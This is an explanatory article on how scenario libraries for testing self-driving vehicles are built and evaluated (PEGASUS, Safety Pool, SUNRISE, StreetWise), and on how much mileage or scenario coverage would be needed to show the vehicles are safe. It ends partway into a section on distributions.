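# How scenario libraries for self-learning autonomous vehicles are built, and how much they must cover

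## Why driving situations cannot be listed in advance

An autonomous vehicle is a car or lorry that drives itself. Its software uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) to steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers train much of this software on examples of driving instead of writing a rule for every case, so its behaviour depends heavily on the examples. To train and test it, companies build scenario libraries, which are large, searchable collections of short traffic situations recorded on public roads, staged on test tracks and produced in simulation. They hope that a vehicle will then rarely meet a situation it wasn't trained or tested for.

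### From a drive to a scenario

A test car is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway, in daylight, on dry asphalt. A car on its right, travelling at 95 km/h, moves into its lane 18 metres ahead. The test car brakes gently, the gap opens again, and eight seconds later the traffic is back to normal. The test car's computers have logged all of this in an hour-long record of otherwise uneventful driving.

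An engineer or a search program cuts the eight seconds out of the log and describes the road, the conditions, the road users, and what each of them does from second to second. This description is the scenario. It leaves out most of what the cameras recorded, and whether the omissions matter depends on the software under test. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review of how engineers measure scenarios, gives the example of the colour of the car in front, which belongs in the description only if the tested system reacts to colour.

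Testers want to cover more than this one instance. They keep the course of events fixed (a car from the next lane moves in ahead of the test car) and vary the quantities: the test car's speed from 80 to 130 km/h, the speed difference from 0 to 40 km/h, the gap from 5 to 60 metres, and the duration of the lane change from 2 to 8 seconds. A scenario described by ranges or distributions instead of single values is called a logical scenario. Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. The values greatly affect how much time the test car has to brake. In the recorded drive, it closes in at 15 km/h, about 4.2 metres per second, and without braking would cover the 18-metre gap in 4.3 seconds. With a gap of 8 metres and a speed difference of 30 km/h, both within the ranges, it would have just under one second.

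A scenario's exposure is how often it occurs per kilometre or hour of real driving. Analysts can count cut-ins as a type, but not one exact combination of values, because, as de Gelder and colleagues point out, the probability of meeting precisely those values is zero. Analysts instead estimate a probability density over the ranges of values. This takes more data with every quantity they add, so they often assume that the quantities are independent. That seems doubtful for cut-ins, since drivers who leave small gaps may well also change lanes fast.

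Coverage is the share of a declared list of situations or parameter ranges that a library contains. Alexander and colleagues, whose 2015 proposal the review describes, wanted any coverage measure to be a percentage, with 100% achievable in practice. Both requirements depend on a finite list, and even a modest list grows quickly. Dividing each of the four cut-in ranges into ten steps gives 10,000 combinations. Adding six more quantities, such as the curve of the road or the distance of the car behind, and dividing them the same way gives ten billion. One way to avoid this growth is to check each quantity separately, as in a metric that Weissensteiner and colleagues proposed in 2023. But ten well-chosen tests can then include every step of all four ranges, giving 100% coverage after testing only one combination in a thousand.

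Completeness is how far a library contains what really occurs on the road, including situations nobody listed. De Gelder and colleagues found no agreed definition of the term and use it mainly for how fully a single scenario is described. They also quote a definition from Glasmacher and colleagues (2024) that is closer to the sense needed for libraries: a set of scenario types is complete "if all relevant driving situations are adequately captured". This definition allows no degrees of completeness and does not specify what "adequately" means. A library can cover everything on its list and still be far from complete, and examining the library alone cannot show how much is missing. Engineers can only estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next situation on the road is of a type the library lacks.

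### The open context

A company declares an operating domain for its vehicle, the roads, weather, speeds and traffic it designs the vehicle to handle (called the "operational design domain" in the standards). For the car in the example, this might be motorways by day, without snow. Even with this restriction, the possible driving situations cannot all be listed in advance.

Even on a motorway, designers cannot list every driving situation in advance. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the motorway as an easy case because designers know the typical conditions, the typical objects and how these typically behave. There is still a small chance of a surprise, such as a cyclist or a pedestrian where the law allows neither. More generally, the paper argues that "literally anything physically possible can happen in reality".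 Designers have to separate the relevant part of the world from the irrelevant part to get a finite specification they can build to, but any line they draw is wrong somewhere. New traffic signs and traffic rules also keep changing what the vehicle must handle.

Even deciding what counts as the same situation takes judgement. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which the sensors report much the same free space ahead. In one, a queue stands in the right lane of a motorway and the car may use the open lane. In the other, a school has just let out, a bus is waiting across the street, and children may step out between parked cars. It also matters whether it is a school day or a holiday. A library that describes scenes by geometry alone would count the two as the same situation, and its coverage figure would not show the mistake.

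In *Safe AI*, Harald Rueß and Simon Burton (2022) use the term open context for an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every possible set of conditions. They write that carmakers greatly reduce their uncertainty about the operating context by collecting all kinds of driving scenarios from worldwide fleets of real and virtual vehicles. In effect, the carmakers try to close off the set of possible situations and build a "digital rail", on which a car would only meet situations its makers had prepared for. But there are so many possible anomalies that collecting them takes a lot of resources, and according to Rueß and Burton it is unclear how anyone could determine that the collection is large enough.

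Their example of an anomaly is a fatal Tesla crash, for which they cite the company's own account and the US crash investigators. They attribute the crash to a very rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. None of these is unusual on its own. A library could easily contain many examples of white trucks, bright skies, high trailers and crossing traffic, and still lack this combination.

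### A situation in the library can still go wrong

Even if the library contains the cut-in with exactly the values of the recorded drive, the software may still handle it badly. Rueß and Burton distinguish this uncertainty, about what a trained model does with a given input, from uncertainty about which situations will occur on the road. Part of the uncertainty about the model comes from training. Most learned driving software uses neural networks, whose settings are found by trial and improvement, and the resulting network can give wrong answers even for examples from its own training data. A tiny change in the input, in the extreme case to a single pixel, can also produce a completely different output.

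A network is resilient at an input x if it gives the same or a similar output for every input x′ whose distance from x is smaller than some fixed ε. Testers rely on this property when they divide the range of gaps into ten steps and run one test in each, because they assume that the result at 18 metres also holds at 17 and at 20. Where the network is not resilient, that assumption fails, and a filled box in the coverage table proves little beyond the single point tested. Adding more scenarios does not by itself solve this problem. Rueß and Burton advise deciding how much uncertainty in the model the rest of the vehicle can tolerate, and designing the other components around that.

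### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a working radar can report a manhole cover as an obstacle. Rueß and Burton, citing a draft of the standard, divide the operating context into four areas: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. A situation is known if the developers have identified it, and safe if the vehicle gets through it at acceptable risk.

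A cut-in at 40 metres that the car handles in every test is known safe, while one at 8 metres that ends in a simulated collision is known unsafe. An unknown unsafe situation is one that the car would not handle safely and that nobody has recorded or thought of. For example, a car towing a trailer on a long bar might cut in, and the software might mistake the gap between car and trailer for free road. Unknown safe situations, such as perhaps a cut-in by a hearse, are also on no list, but the car would handle them.

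Engineers use a library differently in each area. They keep known safe scenarios as permanent tests, so that they notice when a later version of the software fails one. They use known unsafe scenarios to correct or retrain the software and then to check the correction. If that does not work, the company can still take the situation out of the operating domain. A library helps with the unknown unsafe area only by growing, through recordings, simulation and deliberate search. Each unsafe scenario found this way becomes a known one that engineers can start working on. The search will also bring in many unknown safe scenarios, because nobody can tell them from dangerous ones before testing them. Finding these prevents no crashes, but it widens the range of situations that the tests cover.

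Rueß and Burton summarize the aim as enlarging the known safe area by shrinking the known unsafe one and discovering as many new unsafe scenarios as possible with a given level of effort. This aim does not define when the search is finished. Some residual risk always remains, and how much is acceptable is a question for standards and law. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" also hold only for one version of the software. After retraining, a scenario can change from known safe to unsafe even though its description stays the same.

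### What driven miles can prove

There is an obvious alternative to all this describing and sorting, which is to let the cars drive and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far they would have to go. In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F, here 0.0000000109, and the chance of a mile without one R = 1 − F. The chance of n such miles in a row is then Rⁿ. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, one can claim with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that its death rate is no worse than F. Solved for the distance, with 95% confidence:

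n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions. The first was how many miles it takes to measure the rate to within 20%. The second was how many it takes to show that the rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement if it exists. They repeated the calculations for injuries and for crashes of any kind, which are far more common.

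| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

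When they wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project has since become Waymo, a robotaxi company under Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, all in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo (2026) announced that total, its latest, on 24 September. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in July.

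That does not complete RAND's proof, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths and these were not. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a report on the Arizona news site tucson.com, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being struck by another car, which fled. Nothing in the account suggests that the Waymo car drove badly, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of blame. With one death, Kalra and Paddock's general formula raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it averages over all American roads, and Waymo itself advises against comparing its city driving with a national average. The company claims no separate result on deaths and says it has too few miles for one.

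The mileage does provide meaningful evidence about injuries. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of the American car insurers, checked a smaller stretch of 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, though, the institute found an overall crash rate 4% above that of human drivers.

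The software adds a further difficulty. In vehicles now on the road, "self-learning" roughly means the cycle that Marko and colleagues described in 2020, in which cars send road data to the company, its developers analyse the data and improve the software, now mostly by retraining it, and the cars receive the new version as an update. Between updates, the driving software usually stays the same.

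The RAND formula uses a single R, which assumes that the same unchanging driver covered every mile. Waymo adds up the miles of many software releases, arguing that splitting the total would weaken the statistics and that studies of emergency braking also pool systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes so far, but it is much less useful for judging the version released next month. At 50 million miles a quarter, one version would have to run unchanged on the entire fleet for more than sixteen months, without a death, to reach 275 million miles by itself.

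Safety engineers knew about the problem long before robotaxis existed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock mention neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, whose work in aerospace came almost a quarter of a century earlier. In the same exchange, Philip Koopman, another safety engineer, called Kalra and Paddock's paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations.

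Waymo evaluates each release candidate against acceptance criteria before releasing it, and later uses the accumulated mileage to check whether those evaluations were sound. A release candidate has no road miles of its own, so engineers need situations they can rerun on it to evaluate it before release.

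## PEGASUS, Safety Pool and SUNRISE: libraries shared between companies

A car cutting in on a German motorway poses much the same problem to BMW's software as to Volkswagen's, so it seems wasteful for each company to collect its own scenarios. Sharing is even more useful for rare situations, because one company's test cars may drive for years without meeting a particular one. In the German project PEGASUS, carmakers and suppliers agreed on one method and one database. Safety Pool, run from Britain, lets organisations trade scenarios. The European project SUNRISE leaves every database where it is and lets users search them together.

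### What went into the PEGASUS library

PEGASUS ran from January 2016 to June 2019. *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function*, a presentation by Form, Volkswagen's head of vehicle technology research, lists 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel, Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The project cost about €34.5 million, of which €16.3 million came from public subsidies. The partners worked on a single example, a "highway chauffeur" that drives at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams, changes lanes and brakes in an emergency. BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, describes this as a level 3 function, meaning the driver may do something else but must take over when prompted.

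*PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on its part of the work (Speh, Brade and colleagues), sorts the library's material by its source and by what a test on it can prove. Accident databases supply crashes that human drivers caused. If the automated car gets through a reconstructed crash unharmed, that is evidence that it drives better than a person, and if it crashes too, it has done no worse than the person did. Field trials, recorded everyday driving and simulator studies supply ordinary situations and near misses that people handled, so a failure in one of these counts against the car.

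Experts supply the remaining material. They derive requirements from observed traffic and from the rules that drivers are known to break. They also look for automation risks, which are situations that the car might handle badly but a person would handle easily. A failure in one of these situations always counts against the car.

Accidents have to be reconstructed from records, and if the reconstruction is simpler than the real event, the car may avoid a crash that was easier to avoid than the one the human driver had. An expert may suspect an automation risk but write a scenario that does not trigger it. In both cases, passing the test is not evidence that the car can handle the real accident or the suspected risk.

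### The cut-in in layers

PEGASUS describes every scene in layers, so that engineers can change one part and keep the rest. Form's presentation shows five, and the project later added a sixth for digital information. The recorded cut-in from the beginning, with the test car at 110 km/h and a car at 95 km/h moving in 18 metres ahead, looks like this:

| Layer | What it holds | The recorded cut-in |
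|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Lanes, markings, curves, surface | Motorway with at least three lanes, asphalt |
| 2. Fixed traffic equipment | Signs, barriers, traffic lights | Whatever signs and barriers stand along the stretch |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, cones, diversions | None |
| 4. Moving objects | Road users and what they do | Test car in the middle lane, slower car moving in from the right |
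| 5. Environment | Light, weather, temperature | Daylight, dry |
| 6. Digital information | Map data, radio messages between vehicles | None used |

Engineers can now add roadworks to layer 3, or rain to layer 5, without changing what the two cars do. The layers aren't fully independent, though, because rain in layer 5 makes the road surface in layer 1 slippery and changes the gaps that drivers leave. Changing only the weather therefore produces a scene that is easy to simulate but may never occur in quite that form.

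### From recordings to distributions

Each recorded cut-in gives only one set of values, so analysts need many to learn which values are common. Test cars with sensors collect them slowly. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed German motorways from drones instead. In 16.5 hours at six places, they recorded 110,000 vehicles, which together drove 45,000 km and completed 5,600 lane changes within view.

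These drone recordings include no test car, so *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) treats each of the more than 100,000 vehicles as the test car once and describes the traffic around it. It leaves out the last 100 metres of each vehicle's track, because vehicles ahead would otherwise disappear from the data when they left the drone's view. It found 2,992 cut-ins.

Most of these were harmless, so the researchers kept only the 362 cut-ins in which the other car was driving at less than 95% of the test car's speed and was less than two seconds ahead of it. Our example would have passed this filter, since 95 km/h is 86% of 110 km/h and the test car covers 18 metres in about 0.6 seconds.

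The recordings cover 45,000 km, so this is very roughly one cut-in every 15 km and one close cut-in by a slower car every 125 km. The true intervals are somewhat shorter, because the search ignored the end of every track. Such counts give a first estimate of exposure. The 362 cases also show how the speed differences and gaps are distributed within the ranges of the logical scenario. In Form's diagram of the method, each logical scenario enters the simulation with its parameter space and the exposure of its parameters.

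Drones probably film mostly in daylight and decent weather, so the recordings have little to tell about night or heavy rain.

### Choosing tests from a million

Suppose the testers add two quantities to the four that already describe the cut-in: how hard the other car brakes afterwards, and the distance to the car behind. With ten values for each of the six quantities, there are one million concrete scenarios. The 362 recorded cut-ins can cover at most 362 of them, or less than 0.04%. For the rest, the testers rely on the shape of the distribution they assumed.

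Form's own example, the end of a traffic jam in a rainy curve, has ten quantities, including the curve radius (0.6 to 0.9 km), the speed of the jam (0 to 30 km/h), the test car's speed (80 to 130 km/h) and the size of the raindrops (20 to 100 micrometres). At ten values each, these again make ten billion combinations. If each run takes eight seconds, one simulator running in real time would need about three months for the million cut-ins and roughly 2,500 years for the jam. A thousand simulators would still need two and a half years for the jam, and the company would have to repeat the runs after retraining.

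So testers have to choose which scenarios to run. One way is to group scenarios that demand the same ability from the car and run one from each group. For example, all cut-ins where gentle braking is enough might form one group. If the grouping is wrong, the library may well contain a scenario that the car would fail but that nobody runs. Speh and colleagues therefore treat variation as a check on the grouping. Testers take a scenario the car has passed and change its values slightly. If the car then fails, this casts doubt on both the car and the grouping, and therefore on every earlier pass that was taken to cover a whole group.

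Another way is to rank scenarios by criticality, meaning how close they come to a crash. This works for cut-ins, where a short time to collision signals danger. It fails for automation risks, and Speh and colleagues rule it out for them. In the earlier example, a radar reports a manhole cover as an obstacle. When a human drives over the cover, the recording shows an uncritical scene, so the filter would discard it before anyone could test it.

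In Form's scheme, all the logical scenarios then go to simulation, where a program automatically varies their values to search for critical cases. Testers run selected scenarios with a real car on a proving ground, including the critical ones found in simulation. They also drive on public roads to look for surprises, following guidelines for route, weather and time of day but without a scenario to reproduce. Whatever they record goes back into the database.

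In simulation, the car might fail the cut-in at gaps below 9 metres when the other car brakes straight after moving in. The testers would repeat a few of those cases on the track with a soft dummy car. If the real car brakes later than the simulated one, they also learn that the simulator doesn't reproduce the car's braking accurately.

*Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS Methode*, a University of Stuttgart overview by Göhner, Löcklin and Weyrich, says that the method ends in an argument for the safety of automated driving systems. Speh and colleagues call much the same reading a misunderstanding, which they repeatedly had to correct among the project's own partners. They say the argument gives reasons for believing that the method is suitable for proving safety on motorways. Showing that a particular car is safe requires test results, which PEGASUS did not set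 out to deliver for any product.

They recommend using a scenario database, which can help engineers check their assumptions, but comparing against one does not guarantee that no gaps in knowledge remain. A database helps only indirectly in finding conditions that nobody knew would confuse the car, for example when a randomly chosen or varied scenario happens to contain one.

### From motorways to junctions

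VVM, the successor project that began in 2019, applied the method to city traffic, with junctions as its main example. On a motorway everyone travels in the same direction, so there are fairly few ways for another car to get into the test car's path. At a junction paths cross at many angles, pedestrians and cyclists are involved, and much depends on who has priority and whether they insist on it. Zlocki (2019), from the engineering company fka, presented inD, a set of drone recordings suited to this. It covers four junctions and tracks cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians to within about 10 centimetres.

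Because there are so many possible manoeuvres, VVM's researchers focus more on why a situation becomes dangerous. A parked van that hides a child, for example, can appear in many scenes that involve different manoeuvres. Focusing on causes helps engineers decide what to search for, but the search then depends on which causes they have thought of.

Work on motorways also continued with BASt's *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien (Steuerungs-Typen) für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn* (2022), which aimed to describe the driving task on German motorways completely through a set of base scenarios. Even a full set of manoeuvres would still need a source for the values within each one and for their combinations with weather, roadworks and unusual vehicles.

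### Safety Pool: paying in scenarios

PEGASUS had a fixed group of partners, while WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, and the company Deepen AI opened a library to anyone willing to contribute. When it started in March 2021, with support from the British government, organisations could keep private libraries on it, share some with chosen partners and publish others (James, 2021, *WMG launches world's largest public scenario database for AV testing*). Members of the public were also meant to be able to submit difficult situations they had seen on the road.

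Safety Pool's scenarios come from both data and analysis, as in PEGASUS. For *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*, James (2023) interviewed Siddartha Khastgir, who leads verification and validation at WMG. His group searches accident databases, insurance claims and recorded driving for patterns behind crashes and near misses. It also analyses how a system's design could lead to failures and writes scenarios to provoke them. Khastgir considers scenarios that reveal failures the most valuable.

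An official who approves vehicles wants to read what happens in a test, while a simulator needs a file it can execute. WMG therefore gave the library's description language two levels. At the readable level, our cut-in might be "a slower car in the right lane moves into the test car's lane, close ahead". At the executable level, the same event becomes a starting position and speed for each car, a condition that starts the lane change, and a duration.

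Several published standards let companies exchange such descriptions. ASAM, an industry association that sets technical standards for car development, publishes OpenSCENARIO, a format for describing what road users do and when. Simulators from different makers can run files in this format. ASAM also publishes OpenLABEL, which specifies how to attach labels and tags to recordings and scenarios. ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for operating domains. According to Khastgir, Safety Pool complies with all of these standards, and users can search it by operating domain. For example, the maker of a motorway chauffeur can search for motorway scenarios in daylight.

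New users see only the public part of the library. To access the restricted part, they need credits, which they earn by contributing scenarios. The operators score these scenarios for uniqueness and validity. Khastgir says, "No organization can buy their way into the database financially".

By early 2023 the library held more than 250,000 scenarios, and more than 500 organisations had enrolled. Its makers call it the largest public scenario library in the world. The count is hard to interpret. Khastgir says that WMG treats scenarios at the logical level, and the single logical cut-in above stands for a million concrete tests. Two libraries of 250,000 scenarios could therefore differ enormously in content, depending on how finely their makers divide traffic into types. Khastgir, who does not think a large amount of content should be the aim, says the biggest challenge is making sure that the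 scenarios represent an operating domain completely. He says WMG is working on measures for this.

The credit system also encourages contributors to submit unusual scenarios, because it rewards unique ones. These are useful for finding failures, but analysts also need many ordinary cut-ins to estimate exposure, and the system gives contributors no reason to submit them.

### SUNRISE and SYNERGIES: one search across many databases

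Safety Pool is one of several such collections. France has ADScene, the Netherlands has StreetWise (which estimates how many situations it still lacks), Germany has scenario.center, and Japan has Sakura. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain that these are hard to combine because each organisation or consortium collects scenarios in a limited area, often a single country, and builds its database around its own structure and formats, and often one particular use. Both work at TNO, the Dutch research organisation behind StreetWise, and SYNERGIES funded their paper, so they have a stake in the plan they describe.

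SUNRISE, a project under the European Union's research programme, developed what it calls a federation layer. The databases stay with their owners, who each build one interface to the layer, and users deal only with the layer. Someone testing a motorway chauffeur would describe the operating domain and the requirements once. The layer searches the connected databases, and the user turns the scenarios it returns into concrete tests for the simulator, the track or the road. With ten databases and fifty users, the owners build ten interfaces. Without the layer, each user would have to learn every database, for a total of up to five hundred connections.

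For this to work, the databases need shared tags, or a search for "cut-in" will miss a database that files the same event under "lane change ahead of ego" (the ego vehicle is the car being tested). They also need a shared format such as OpenSCENARIO, or users will find scenarios they can't run. OpenLABEL and OpenSCENARIO standardize how tags and scenarios are written, but database owners can still define a cut-in differently. The highD recordings contained 2,992 cut-ins before filtering for speed and distance, and 362 after. If one database used the broad definition and another the narrow one, their counts for the same traffic would differ by a factor of about eight.

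A user who adds up the results of a pooled search may also count some events more than once, because highD is available to researchers everywhere and several databases may contain scenarios from the same drone recordings. And if all the databases contain mostly fine-weather recordings, combining them gives a larger collection that still has few scenarios in bad weather.

SYNERGIES, the follow-up project, is meant to deal with some of this. For searches that draw on several databases, it is developing measures of how representative a set of scenarios is and how well the set covers a given operating domain. It is also developing tools that record how a user searched and what the search returned, so that someone else can reconstruct it later. An authority might well want to do that, since a manufacturer who chooses the search terms partly determines which scenarios its vehicle is tested on.

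In 2025 Op den Camp and de Gelder described the SUNRISE layer, the common point of access, as developed and the SYNERGIES measures as work in progress. Their paper explains how a search should run but reports no results from an actual search. A user who draws scenarios from four databases still needs an independent way to tell how much of the operating domain they cover together.

### What companies keep to themselves

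All of these libraries depend on contributions, and companies have good reasons to hold back. Recording and labelling traffic is expensive, and sharing the results spares competitors that expense. The most useful scenarios are also the most awkward to share. A company usually knows that a situation is hard because its own software failed in it, so sharing the scenario shows rivals where the software is weak, and the scenario might be used as evidence in court after a crash. Raw recordings also show faces and number plates, so they are subject to privacy law.

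The existing arrangements are consistent with this. Public money paid for nearly half of PEGASUS, and highD is free for non-commercial use only. Khastgir says that companies should not compete on safety, yet Safety Pool still needs credits to get them to contribute. A company can earn these credits with valid, original scenarios that its own car handles well, without sharing the ones that gave it the most trouble.

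Some knowledge would also be much less useful to other companies than to the one that shared it. A reconstructed crash or near miss between human drivers is a fair test for any car, but a risk created by automation often depends on one combination of sensors and software. A scene that causes errors in one company's radar may be trivial for another company's lidar. The shared libraries are therefore likely to cover dangers familiar to human drivers better than the new ones that automated cars introduce.

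### Should everyone take the same test?

A common test library would still be useful because authorities could compare manufacturers' results, and a small company could test against rare situations it could never afford to record. Op den Camp and de Gelder think that only joint efforts can gather enough scenarios to cover a whole operating domain, including its improbable situations. Regulators have begun to write some standard scenarios into vehicle law.

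Khastgir says there will be no "golden set" of tests for everybody, because each system needs tests that suit its operating domain and design. For example, a motorway cut-in at 130 km/h is not a useful test for a low-speed shuttle in a town centre. A large library that can be searched by operating domain mostly answers this objection to a single list.

Tuning is harder to deal with. Suppose an authority publishes a hundred concrete cut-ins that every car must pass. A company can retrain its software on those until it passes them all, though they are only one in ten thousand of the million combinations above. This can happen without any cheating, because engineers normally correct the failures they know about, and publishing the test makes these hundred cases better known than any others.

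The authority could publish the logical scenario instead and draw the values on the day of the test. Companies could then prepare only by handling the whole range, which is what the authority wants. They would still have a reason to concentrate on the published types, and an unlisted type, such as a car towing a trailer on a long bar, would get no attention. Keeping part of the library secret would help, but this is difficult when companies supply the scenarios, since each has seen, and has probably trained on, the ones it contributed.

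Retraining makes this worse over time. Once engineers have used a failed scenario to correct the software, a pass on that scenario shows that the correction worked, but it is much weaker evidence about similar situations the software has not seen. The library needs situations that nobody has trained on yet to provide independent evidence about the next version, and many more people train on a shared library than on a private one.

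## StreetWise: estimating how many situations a library has missed

Nobody can tell how many scenarios a handpicked collection is missing without knowing how much ordinary driving the collectors went through to find the ones they have. TNO's StreetWise database allows at least an estimate, because its scenarios come from continuous recordings and TNO counts the routine ones as well as the dangerous ones. Biologists use similar counts to estimate how many species they have not yet found, and several research groups have tried comparable methods on traffic.

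### What TNO takes from a recording

*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes the StreetWise process, which starts from lists of objects instead of raw camera and radar data. For every road user near the test car, the car's software supplies an identity number, a type (such as lorry or pedestrian), a position, a speed and a heading, updated from moment to moment. These lists take up about a hundredth of the space of the raw data and look much the same whoever made the sensors. TNO uses the car's position and the time to look up the road layout on a map and the weather in weather records.

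A program then divides each road user's track into activities, such as decelerating, keeping speed, following a lane or changing to the lane on the left. In the recorded cut-in described at the beginning, the test car is following its lane at a steady speed when the car on its right changes lane to the left. A second program searches the activities for this combination. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020), which introduced the method, gives two reasons for separating these steps. Many scenario types include a lane change, so detecting lane changes once for all of them saves effort, and the same search works on recordings from a car or from a camera above the road.

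The activities serve as tags, and the same few seconds of driving can belong to several scenario types. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes this as an advantage over schemes with mutually exclusive types. In an example from de Gelder and colleagues, another car overtakes the test car as it enters a tunnel. The event contains five scenarios: a cut-out behind the test car, an overtaking manoeuvre, a drive through a tunnel, a cut-in ahead and a widening gap.

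*Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023) reports that a search of this kind found 215,090 scenarios of only three types in a public set of drives that Waymo's cars recorded. The researchers first tried their program on simulated traffic, where they knew every event and so could check the results.

For every scenario, StreetWise stores a few quantities, such as the speeds, gap and duration of a cut-in, and TNO estimates their distribution from many cases. TNO also knows how many hours the cars drove, so it can calculate exposure. The risk from a scenario type C is then:

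Risk(C) = E[n_C] × ∫ p(I(S)) R(S) p(S|C) dS

E[n_C] is the expected number of such scenarios per hour, and p(S|C) is the probability density of one concrete scenario S within the type. R(S) is 1 if the car crashes when a simulator runs S, and 0 if it does not. p(I(S)) is the chance that the crash injures someone. Suppose a car meets seven cut-ins an hour and crashes in one in a million of them, and one crash in ten causes an injury. The risk from cut-ins is then 7 × 0.000001 × 0.1 injuries per hour, or one injury in about 1.4 million hours.

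TNO estimates a car's total risk by combining the risks of all the scenario types in its library. A missing type adds nothing to the total, so an incomplete library makes the car look safer than it is. In TNO's *Objective safety rating of autonomous vehicles coming closer* (2023), de Gelder predicted that StreetWise would soon express the safety of a self-driving vehicle in a single figure. He said Torc, a developer of autonomous trucks, intended to use the method to decide whether its technology was safe enough. Anyone relying on such a figure would also need to know how much the library is missing.

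TNO grades its scenario types from 1 to 5. At level 1, someone has thought of the type. At level 3, a program can detect it, and at level 5, TNO has accurate figures for how often it occurs and how well the program finds it. In July 2024, TNO could detect dozens of types automatically. These types covered most of what happens on motorways, but city traffic needed many more.

TNO also checks that every moment of a recording belongs to at least one scenario. This reveals driving that fits no scenario description, but a car towing a trailer on a long bar could still be classed as an ordinary cut-in. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) addresses how well such a database covers a declared operating domain, which also depends on what people thought to declare.

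### Waiting for every type to turn up

A football sticker album fills quickly at first, but the last few stickers take much longer to find. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) applies it to traffic, with scenario types in place of stickers.

Suppose a type makes up a share p of all scenes. The chance that a random scene is of some other type is 1 − p, so the chance that the type is still missing after n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/100,000, this falls to 5% after about 300,000 scenes. If there are 1,000 such types, the collector has to wait for the last of them, and the chance of having the full set reaches 95% when

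[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

Solving this gives n ≈ 990,000 scenes. A thousand times as many types need only 3.3 times as many scenes, so the number of hidden types matters far less than how rare they are. If every scene lasts eight seconds at 110 km/h, like the recorded cut-in, each of these types occurs about once every 24,000 km, and collecting them all takes about 240,000 km of driving. Collecting a thousand types that each occur once in 10 million km would take about 100 million km.

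Nobody knows p for a type that hasn't been seen, so Hauer and colleagues add one imaginary type to the known ones and choose a probability for it. They simulate drawing scenes at random until every type has appeared, repeat this many times, and find how many scenes were enough in 95% or 99% of the runs. If the library contains more scenes than that, they call its list of types complete down to the chosen probability.

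They tried this on four sets of scenario types. Three were invented, and the fourth, with six types of city traffic, was based on recorded American driving. One of the invented sets has 50,000 motorway scenes of 45 types. Finding a hypothetical type that makes up one scene in 10,000, with 99% confidence, takes 46,561 scenes, so this library is large enough. For a type that makes up one scene in 100,000, it takes 512,982, so the library is too small. The formula gives about 460,500 for this second case, so the simulation's figure seems to be about 11% too high, but the library is too small by either figure.

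A library could pass as "complete" and still lack a situation that an ordinary driver meets several times a year. With eight-second scenes at motorway speed, a situation that occurs in one scene in 10,000 comes up once every 2,400 km.

Hauer and colleagues also claim slightly too much when they conclude that there is a 99% probability that no such type exists. Their calculation shows that the type would have had a 99% chance of turning up if it existed. How likely it is to exist also depends on how many unseen types one expected beforehand, and in traffic there are good reasons to expect many.

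### When a distribution settles down

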